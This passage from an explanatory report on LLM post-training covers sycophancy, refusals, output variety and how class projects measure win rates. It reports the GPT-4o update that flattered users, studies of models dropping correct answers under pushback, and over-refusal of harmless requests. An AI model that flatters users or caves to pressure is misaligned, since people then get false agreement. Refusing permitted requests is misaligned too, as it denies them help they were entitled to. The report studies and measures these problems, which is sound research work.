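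Students can more safely copy Ai2's filter, which only discards some preference pairs. Their models will probably do somewhat worse on tasks that need long answers, and their measured win rate may fall even if the model improves, because the judge may also favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing a single bias, in this case length, shifts optimization pressure toward others, such as formatting or tone.

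### Agreement with the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, the company wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Offline tests and a small live trial had gone well. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

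OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. Public preference data offers some independent evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the responses in three human-labelled datasets by how much each agreed with the user. They distinguish warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, which is endorsing a claim that should be corrected.

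In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. This gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from annotators in five countries. Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the most similar to people pressing a thumbs-up button, because they are members of the public judging answers to their own questions.

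A weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Among the Helpful and Harmless pairs that differ in agreement, the more agreeable response wins 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35 under Bradley–Terry. If a reward model learned agreement as a separate trait and training reached the ideal solution, the odds of the agreeable response would rise by a factor of 1.4 with β at 1, and by a factor of 35 with β at 0.1. Real training stops well short of that solution.

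LLM judges can also push models toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasized these values had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that rubrics can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often they do. Without any training, placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Class projects have no returning users, stored profiles or ratings from people with a stake in the answer, so they leave out this part of the problem.

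The published stages of open recipes give a more complicated picture of sycophancy than the GPT-4o case, which makes preference training look like the main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three benchmarks on every stage of Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. The pushback benchmark measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues. The opinion benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, so 50 per cent is neutral. The advice benchmark averages several signs of flattery, such as accepting a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

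| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
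| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice benchmark, the base models already scored between 41 and 53 per cent, and most of the further increase came by the end of SFT. On opinions, OLMo 3's largest increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many people would expect to be neutral. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has an important gap, because much of the SFT data came from leading models that had already gone through preference training. SFT can therefore pass on a tendency to agree that preference training created in those models. The same can happen when Stanford's students train models to imitate GPT-4o's responses in SmolTalk.

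Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of DPO on the same OLMo 3 7B. They asked multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The SFT model already gave in 60 per cent of the time to the messages in the pushback benchmark above, some of which offer reasons and citations, so DPO had less room to raise the rate there.

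*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such studies disagree. Across 13 checkpoints from five families, mostly at 7B and 8B, two behaviours had separate origins. Base models already shift toward a claim in the prompt, and shift further when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up an answer after the user objects mostly appears later. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned more of them. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave way most often and DPO reduced the rate, which agrees with both Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues.

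DPO's effect on agreement therefore isn't fixed, and seems to depend most on which models write the pairs. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in half of Olmo 3's pairs, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models on pairs from different writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Swapping the labels, so that the 0.6B responses were preferred, reduced the trained model's rate to 0.6 per cent.

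A developer could not have found the cause by reading the data. Only 4 per cent of the pairs contain more than one user turn, and only 11 examples include a user correcting a fact. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped. Each pair looks harmless, and the habit seems to come from a slight difference in style across the whole dataset. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones produced an increase at least as large as DPO's.

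Having a judge label responses from a varied pool of models is the most promising remedy in these experiments. Tülu 3's judged pairs slightly lowered the rate of giving in, but replacing their responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B more than doubled it. For Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues got a benchmark average of 57.4 from judged pairs alone and 60.4 from combining them with pairs labelled by model size. Dropping the pairs labelled by size would therefore lower the average by about three points and require judging more pairs.

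### Whether a half-billion-parameter model can be sycophantic

A student can easily train a half-billion-parameter model to write "You're right, I apologize for the confusion", but that counts as sycophancy only if the model had a better answer to give up. Suppose it gets 40 per cent of four-option questions right. If it knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, it knows 20 per cent and guesses another 20 per cent correctly, so half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Abandoning one of these when the user objects looks the same in the statistics as abandoning an answer it knew.

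Small models may also resist pressure because they barely process the objection. This could be why Qwen3 0.6B rarely gives in, even on questions it answers correctly. A low rate of giving in is therefore poor evidence of honesty in a class project, and none of these studies followed a model of this size through every stage of training.

Yao and colleagues' method can separate deference to the user from a reaction to the mere mention of an answer, and it takes only a few passes through the model per question. They compare the probabilities of the lettered answers before and after adding one sentence to the prompt. "I think the answer is B" makes B more likely, but so does "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about which option is correct. In their models, the bare mention produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. If a student's model reacts equally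 to both sentences, the test shows only that mentioning B makes B more likely. If the claim has a clearly larger effect, and the model was confident of another answer beforehand, then the model is deferring to the user in a meaningful sense. Every base model they tested does this to some degree, so a half-billion-parameter model probably can too.

A class could also try to train the habit away. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a suitable design for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The pairs come from about 1,000 trivia questions, and the preferred response in each disagrees with a mistaken user. A second run uses the same prompts with the labels shuffled at random. Any change that also appears in the shuffled run comes from training itself and not from the preference for disagreement. If the pairs only reward disagreement, the model may learn to reject users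 who are right, so a good set would also include some pairs that reward accepting a valid correction.

### Refusals

In Tülu 3 8B, the safety score fell at both stages after SFT (see the section on data mixtures). Lambert et al. and Ettinger et al. also give scores by stage for other models. The tests may differ between the two recipes, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

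| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO lowered the score in three of the four models. Reinforcement learning lowered it in the two small models and raised it slightly in the two large ones. No change from reinforcement learning exceeds 2.3 points, and without repeated runs any of them could be noise. The 5.9-point drop from DPO at 8B is less likely to be noise.

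Tülu's labels may be a cause, because none of GPT-4o's four ratings measured harm. A refusal of a dangerous request scores low on helpfulness and instruction-following, so it can lose to a response that complies. The reinforcement-learning stage rewards correct mathematics and following stated constraints, so it does not reward refusals either. Even training on pairs that favour refusals can lower the refusal rate, as Razin and colleagues found when they were trying to raise it.

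Tülu's safety score can fall because the model refuses fewer harmful requests or because it refuses more harmless ones, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more dangerous. Users would notice these two changes in very different ways. Only two of the six tests in the score include harmless requests that the model should answer. If half the prompts in those two are harmless, a model that refuses everything would score 100 on four tests and 50 on the other two, averaging 83. That is only two points below the released Tülu 3 8B, which is clearly far more useful.

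Over-refusal tests directly measure how often a model refuses safe requests. The commonly used XSTest contains safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside unsafe questions with similar wording. A model that reacts to single words refuses both. Reporting the two refusal rates separately requires no extra testing and shows when a model has improved one by worsening the other.

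The usual remedy is to keep safety examples in the later stages. Ai2 devoted about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts in Olmo 3's preference data to safety, and the 7B model kept its safety score through DPO, while the 32B model still lost three points. How much safety data lowers other scores depends on the rest of the mixture. In SFT experiments on OLMo 2 with a small base mix, adding safety data cut the average score from 29.0 to 27.0 and the score on a coding test from 23.2 to 14.0. Tülu 3's larger SFT mixture showed almost no such drop.

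Much of this is hard to see at toy scale because the models are so weak. A half-billion-parameter model asked for something harmful may comply with a confused, useless paragraph. A grader that looks for usable harmful content will mark that answer as safe, so the model looks well behaved because it is incompetent. Students should count refusals as well as harmful answers, and they need enough prompts. With 200 prompts and a refusal rate near 90 per cent, each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so a class test of that size could easily miss a drop like the one from reinforcement learning at 8B.

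Many class pipelines also have no refusals to lose. Stanford's default project in 2025 trained for general helpfulness on SmolTalk and UltraFeedback, and its Countdown track doesn't involve refusals. In production, people whose requests are refused have a reason to give a thumbs-down. A developer who trains on those ratings, which class datasets don't include, may unintentionally make the model refuse less.

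### Variety

After preference training, a model asked the same question several times often gives similar answers. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues compared SFT models on summarization and instruction-following with the same models after reinforcement learning on a reward model. The reinforcement-learning models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs for a given prompt varied much less. On some measures their outputs for different prompts also became more alike, which suggests that training had moved them toward one style. Raising the KL penalty did not restore the variety.

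The training objective accounts for part of the loss of variety. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to open a story, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, differences that no reader would care about. With β at 1, the ideal solution raises the probability of the top opening from 10 per cent to 15. With β at 0.1, it raises it to 63 per cent, leaving about as much variety as three equally likely openings would give. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it grows only slightly when the model drops options. A model that writes only one of its ten openings has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, from the model that uses them all.

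In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river", even across models from different companies. They tested finished models, so the shared web text used in pretraining could be as responsible as preference training. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, attribute part of the loss of variety to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text even when an unusual answer is equally good.

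Yao and colleagues tracked how models spread probability over the answers to multiple-choice questions, a narrow kind of variety, at each stage of post-training. They measured each model's lead, the gap in log-probability between its top answer and the runner-up. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. With two competing answers, an increase in the lead from 1 to 5 cuts the chance of sampling the runner-up from 27 per cent to under 1 per cent. In the Tülu 3 family, the lead grew during SFT and again during DPO, then stayed the same through the final stage. Accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points, so the models became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Questions with one right answer should produce a narrow spread, however, so these results are weak evidence about variety in stories or advice.

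Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward works only if the model's responses vary. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If it solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight have uniform rewards, but if it solves the problem 95 per cent of the time, two-thirds do. In runs that started directly from the Olmo 3 base model, Ai2 discarded uniform groups and kept drawing new prompts until the batch was full. This made the loss much steadier, but it meant generating responses that the update never used.

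Those runs also give some evidence that a checkable reward need not destroy variety. On competition problems, Ai2 measured both how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 32 attempts was. A model that always wrote the same solution would score equally on both. Ettinger and colleagues report gains on the 32-attempt measure too, and interpret this as evidence that the model kept its variety. But this is variety in ways of reaching a single number, which is very different from variety in conversation.

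Students can see lost variety with little equipment. In Wang's experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, for example, training made random samples resemble the model's most likely answer. In Countdown, a student can sample 50 answers to the same puzzle before and after RLOO and count the distinct equations. For chat, counting distinct first sentences works well enough. Both sets need the same sampling temperature, and the student should also read the samples, since a broken model's answers can be highly varied.

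The remedies are easy to apply but don't all suit small models. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers at once, each with a stated probability, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure. Larger models benefited more, and a half-billion-parameter model may struggle to follow the instruction. A student can raise the sampling temperature instead, but that makes unlikely tokens more likely, including wrong ones, and a small model becomes incoherent more easily. Stopping preference training earlier keeps more of the SFT model's variety but gives up some of the intended improvement.

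## How success is measured

A class project often sums up its model in one number, which can hide side effects on length, agreement, refusals and variety. The easiest number to get is the training loss, but it had little or no relation to quality in the DPO experiments on Reddit summaries. The average score from the student's own reward model is also unreliable, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Many projects therefore report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a separate judge prefers their model's response to another model's.

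### How class projects compute a win rate

In Stanford's CS224R, Nvidia's 70B reward model scores responses from the student's model and from a reference model, Alibaba's tuned version. Staff count a prompt as 1 if the student's response scores higher and 0 if the reference's does. The win rate is the average of these values, so it ignores how much better or worse each response is. A model that improves most answers slightly and ruins a few can still have a high win rate.

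The win rate also depends on the opponent. *Self Improvement variants on DPO* (2025), a project from that class, compares each model with Alibaba's tuned version and with the students' own SFT and DPO models. Another team reported winning 91.0 per cent of comparisons with the untuned base model and 87.4 per cent with its own SFT model. Those results don't show how it would do against Alibaba's version. A third reported 61 per cent on UltraFeedback at the poster session and 11.25 per cent in its final report, both above the target. The staff had probably switched to a harder opponent or test in between, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

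Countdown scores also need careful interpretation. Stanford's reward for this task is a weighted average of a format score, for a readable answer, and a verification score, for a correct one. The staff expect a score of at least 0.3. If the format score had a weight of 10 per cent and every answer were readable, a score of 0.3 would mean that the model solved 22 per cent of the puzzles, and a score of 0.12 would mean that it solved 2 per cent.

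In the optional part of Stanford's CS336, students compare their 8B model with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The judge is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which needs two GPUs with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each. Students report the win rate with and without length correction. A low win rate can be respectable against a model as strong as GPT-4 Turbo. Tülu 3 8B scored 12.4 per cent on this benchmark after SFT and 34.5 per cent at the end of training.

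### The sampling error of a 45 per cent win rate

Suppose a half-billion-parameter model, trained with SFT and then DPO, wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with Alibaba's tuned version. This is close to what some CS224R students reported. The test prompts are a sample of everything that users might ask, so another set of prompts would give a somewhat different figure. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the standard error is

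$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts, a 45 per cent win rate has a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95 per cent interval (about two standard errors either side) of 35 to 55 per cent. Two equally good models would produce a result of 45 or lower about 18 per cent of the time, so the student can't tell whether the model is worse than its opponent. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.75 points and the interval is about 42 to 48 per cent. Equally good models would produce a result that low about one time in 400, so the same 45 per cent is good evidence that the model is worse.

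Students more often want to know whether one of their own models beats another. If both win about 45 per cent of comparisons against the same reference, and the errors are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 7.0 points on 100 prompts and 2.5 on 805. A gap would have to be about 14 points on 100 prompts, or 5 on 805, to stand out, and many of the gains students hope to find are smaller.

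Testing both models on the same prompts can make a difference between them easier to detect, because the student can then ignore every prompt on which they had the same result. In an invented example with 805 prompts, model A beats the reference on 362 and model B on 394, a gap of 4 points. If the student treats the two results as independent, they are only 1.6 standard errors apart. But if the models' outcomes differ on only 150 prompts, with B beating the reference on 91 of these and A on the other 59, equal models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ninety. This analysis needs no extra compute, only a file that records each model's outcome on each prompt.

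### Tests that developers use and tests they save

A precise score can still mislead if the developers used the same test to make their decisions. Lambert and colleagues therefore split the benchmarks for Tülu 3 into two suites. They consulted the twelve development benchmarks throughout, but didn't look at scores on the seven unseen ones until they had built the models. The unseen suite covers the same skills, except safety. The table pairs one benchmark from each suite for every skill and gives the 8B model's scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training.

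| Skill | Development test | SFT | DPO | Final | Unseen test | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 | AGIEval English | 56.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
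| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average | | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 | | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

Average scores on both suites improved at each stage, which is good evidence that the recipe does more than fit its own tests. Mathematics is the clearest exception. DPO raised scores on MATH by 10.5 points but on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics test by only 0.7. At 70B, it raised MATH scores by 8.6 points and lowered DeepMind Mathematics scores by 0.3.

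Lambert and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and DeepMind Mathematics does not. The trained models used LaTeX on both, which often interfered with their step-by-step working and made the program that extracts the final answer fail. The missing gain is therefore partly a measurement error and partly a real drop in performance caused by a habit learned from one benchmark.

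Answer extraction affected the development score too. Models often ignored the answer format that MATH expects, so Ai2 looked for the answer in three ways, which raised some scores by up to 10 points, about as much as DPO added. Changing the prompt can matter even more. On DeepMind Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2 with a prompt built from worked examples and 54.7 with one that explained the task and the answer format. An older Tülu model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 and 13.6 with the same two prompts, so the choice of prompt determined which model scored higher.

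The gap between 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD may be due to overfitting, or the new constraints may simply be harder. One of them requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has nearly as large a gap, with 80.6 and 26.1. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval. The score changes from individual parts of the training are better evidence than the scores themselves. The persona data in the SFT mixture raised the IFEval score by 19 points without helping on the new constraints, which is overfitting. DPO raised the scores on the two tests by 8.3 and 6.3 points, so most of its gain carried over to the new constraints.

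Small unseen tests are also noisy. The 8B model's coding score fell from 11.5 after SFT to 7.4 at the end, but the BigCodeBench subset has only 148 problems, so the model went from solving 17 to solving 11, a difference too small to mean much. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages improved unseen coding performance. That holds at 70B, where the score rose from 12.2 to 21.6, but not at 8B.

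Tülu 3 also loses its lead over Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on the unseen suite. On the development average, it leads by about two points at both 8B and 70B, and it would still lead by more than one point without the safety score. On the unseen average it trails, with 34.2 against 36.4 at 8B and 47.2 against 51.3 at 70B, and Meta's model scores higher on six of the seven tests at each size. These tests were unseen only for Tülu, and Meta may have used some of them during its own development. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that Meta's post-training is better, but it does show how much a small lead can depend on who chose the tests.

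### Seeds and checkpoints

Even with a fixed test, the result depends on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples among other things. SFT runs with different seeds had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B, while the spread at 8B was only 0.3 points. Two single 70B runs would therefore have to differ by almost 4 points for seed noise to be an unlikely explanation. Many published gains are smaller than that. For example, reinforcement learning raised the 70B model's average from 75.9 to 76.0, although noise at that stage may be smaller than in SFT.

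Lambert and colleagues released the best SFT seed at each size. They also tried averaging the weights of models trained with different seeds, which did no better. Releasing the best run makes sense, but comparing methods by their best runs favours whichever method had more attempts. One self-study comparison of training methods on Qwen 2.5 0.5B uses seed 42 for every run, which lets others reproduce the results, but the ranking could change with a different seed.

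Choosing the best checkpoint within a run creates the same problem. Ai2 picked the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, so the reported results on those two tests partly reflect that selection.

Reporting the score of the best checkpoint can greatly overstate its win rate when the test set is small. Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 45 per cent, and a student tests each on a different set of 100 prompts. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the student would report roughly 53 per cent and conclude that the model beats its reference. Testing all ten on the same prompts would reduce the bias, because their errors would be similar, but wouldn't remove it. The student should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

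Stanford's leaderboard enforces this separation. The staff keep a hidden test set and give students a public one as a rough guide. They also limit the number of submissions, since a student who could submit every checkpoint could use the hidden set to choose the best one.

### Judges with habits of their own

More prompts and fresh tests reduce noise and overfitting, but they can't correct a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing. LLM judges that compare two responses are sensitive to their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this position bias at up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and *CARE* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping the order reversed up to 30 per cent of verdicts.

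Suppose a judge picks the first response in 30 per cent of comparisons regardless of quality. If the student's response always came first, a student exactly as good as its opponent would win 65 per cent of comparisons, which is that 30 per cent plus half of the other 70. A fixed correction is risky because the direction of the bias varies. *CARE* describes a preference for the second answer, while *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes one for the first. Randomizing the order removes the bias on average and needs no extra judgments. Judging every pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties takes twice as many judgments, but also shows how often position decides the verdict. Stanford's reward model scores each response separately, so order can't affect its scores.

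Other biases, including the preference for longer answers, remain even when a judge reads one response at a time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images as well as text were even more vulnerable to wordier versions of the same answer than to changes in order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias at between 0.10 and 0.76 before any remedy, and warns that it could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. A student model that learns to write bullet points may therefore win more comparisons without giving better answers.

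Judges also tend to favour their own writing and that of related models. According to work reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), this may be part of a wider preference for text that is predictable to the judge. If so, hiding the models' names isn't enough to remove the bias, but it is still worthwhile because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that such labels also bias verdicts.

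Tülu 3 8B has a higher win rate than Meta's model on AlpacaEval 2 (34.5% to 24.2%) but a lower one on HREF (32.7% to 38.5%), an unseen test that Ai2 built from human-written prompts in eleven categories. The 70B models show the same reversal. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two tests contain different kinds of request, but the tests also use different judges and opponents. AlpacaEval 2 normally uses GPT-4 Turbo as both, and Tülu learned much of its writing from GPT-4o. HREF uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the judge and the 405B version as the opponent. A related judge could have helped Tülu on AlpacaEval 2 and Meta's model on HREF, but nobody has separated this explanation from the difference in requests.

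Ai2 chose the HREF judge by collecting four human judgments for each pair of responses and measuring how often each of several automatic methods agreed with the majority. The final procedure agreed 69.4 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent agreement between people. The judge is therefore about as good as a typical annotator, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Agreement between two LLM judges would be weaker evidence. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, uses two judges, balanced order and hidden labels, and still treats agreement between the judges as a sign of consistency, not proof that users would agree.

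### What a class can copy

Most of these precautions require few resources for a model with half a billion parameters. Nvidia's hosted reward model comes with 100,000 free calls, enough to score the reference's answers once and evaluate more than 120 models on 805 prompts each, so there is little reason to stop at 100 prompts. Training with three seeds triples the compute, but a student could still do it for the final comparison, if not for the whole sweep.

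Setting aside an unseen test takes some thought but almost no money. Stanford's Countdown prompts use three or four numbers, so five-number puzzles would test whether the model has learned to search for solutions or only to handle familiar sizes. In an instruction-following project, the student could write ten new constraints that a program can check and save them for the final evaluation.

Extra tests are also needed to show what a win rate leaves out. A model could win 60 per cent of comparisons while its arithmetic gets worse, if few of the test prompts involve arithmetic. Ohio State's handout, *CSE 5525 Default Project Spring 2026* (2026), requires students to report how preference training changes refusals, factual accuracy, variety and resistance to adversarial prompts. The self-study comparison on Qwen has a useful rule that a gain of 5 points on IFEval doesn't count as a win if the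 score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, drops by 8.

A single win rate also can't show which stage of the pipeline produced the result. If an SFT-plus-DPO model wins 45 per cent of comparisons and the student never tested the SFT model, DPO may have helped, done nothing or made the model worse. To find out, the student needs the SFT model's score on the same prompts, with the same judge and sampling settings. *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF*, a self-study project that used PPO, compared its trained model with the starting model. The starting model won most of the comparisons, and the trained model had more trouble with stopping and repetition. The project claims only to have built a working pipeline with useful diagnostics, and plans a review by people who don't know which model wrote which answer.

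Students can do a small version of that review themselves. CS336 asks them to read ten prompts on which their model lost and say whether they disagree with the judge. Ten prompts are enough to catch a badly broken judge, but a student who agrees with all ten verdicts could still disagree with a quarter of the judge's verdicts overall. Reading only losses also misses undeserved wins, which inflate the model's result. A better sample would mix wins and losses and hide the verdicts and model names until the student has chosen the better response.

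## The same recipe at one billion parameters and above

A class that scores its model after every stage can see which stage helped, but only at the size it can train. Ai2 has published such scores for models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, all trained with versions of the Tülu 3 recipe. These are the closest public results to a controlled test of model size. The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, is at the upper edge of the toy range, so it also links toy and production pipelines.

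### Scores after each stage

Each cell below gives a model's scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The 1B figures come from Ai2's public model page, *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*. The average covers ten benchmarks for OLMo 2 and twelve for Tülu 3, whose average also includes coding tests. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
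| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 / 40.6 / 42.7 | 52.1 / 59.0 / 68.3 | 13.2 / 14.1 / 20.7 | 50.5 / 67.1 / 70.1 | 93.2 / 89.9 / 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 / 55.9 / 56.5 | 74.6 / 82.6 / 85.1 | 25.3 / 30.3 / 32.5 | 66.9 / 73.0 / 72.3 | 94.6 / 93.7 / 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 / 62.0 / 63.4 | 76.3 / 82.3 / 87.4 | 29.5 / 35.2 / 39.2 | 68.6 / 80.2 / 82.6 | 94.3 / 90.3 / 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 / 68.8 / 68.8 | 78.4 / 85.7 / 87.6 | 35.9 / 46.8 / 49.7 | 72.4 / 83.8 / 85.6 | 93.8 / 91.9 / 85.9 |
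| Tülu 3 8B | 60.1 / — / 65.1 | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 / 75.9 / 76.0 | — / 93.5 / 93.5 | — | — | — |
| Tülu 3 405B | — / — / 80.7 | — | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | — | 87.7 / 85.5 / 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, long reasoning | 70.3 / 72.9 / 74.1 | — | — | — | — |
| Olmo 3 7B, direct answers | — | — | — | — | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, direct answers | — | — | — | — | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 |

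The last average for the long-reasoning Olmo 3 comes from an experimental run of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, and its average covers different benchmarks from the others. The OLMo 2 rows are the best to compare because Ai2 ran the same tests on all four models.

All three stages work at one billion parameters. DPO raised the 1B model's score on eight of the ten benchmarks, and RLVR then raised its GSM8K score by another 9.3 points. So if a student's 1B model gets worse after DPO, its size alone doesn't explain the decline.

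### Where DPO's effect grows with size

DPO's gain in the OLMo 2 average rises steadily with size, from 3.7 points at 1B to 7.1 at 32B. Most of that trend comes from AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The same improvement adds far fewer percentage points for a model that starts at 2.4 per cent than for one that starts at 16.9. The odds of winning (the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) allow a fairer comparison, because under the Bradley–Terry model a given gain in reward multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts.

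| OLMo 2 model | DPO's gain in the average | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Factor by which DPO multiplied the odds of winning | Gain in the average without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.7 | 2.4% → 9.5% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 4.5 | 10.2% → 27.9% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 13B | 5.4 | 11.5% → 38.3% | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 7.1 | 16.9% → 44.1% | 3.9 | 4.8 |

DPO multiplied the odds by between 3.4 and 4.8, with no trend by model size, so by this measure the 1B model improved about as much as the 32B in the judge's ratings. Without AlpacaEval 2, the gain in the average is also about the same from 1B to 13B, and only the 32B model gains noticeably more.

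DPO's gains on GSM8K are similarly stable, at between 6.0 and 8.0 points for all four sizes. On MATH, the gain grows with model size, from 0.9 points at 1B to 5.0 at 7B, 5.7 at 13B and 10.9 at 32B, and converting the scores to odds doesn't remove the trend. At 1B, DPO mainly improved instruction-following, raising the IFEval score by 16.6 points. A student who trained only a 1B model might reasonably conclude that preference data teaches a model to follow instructions but does little for hard mathematics, which would be wrong for the same recipe at 32B.

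The Tülu 3 models complicate the trend on MATH. DPO added 10.5 points at 8B, about as much as it added to the OLMo 2 model four times that size, and 8.6 at 70B, but it lowered the score by 3.5 at 405B. Most models in the pool that wrote the preference pairs were probably weaker at mathematics than the 405B model, so training on some of those pairs may have made it worse. Limited tuning may also explain the drop, since Lambert and colleagues could do very little at that size. They did not test either explanation.

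### Where reinforcement learning stops helping

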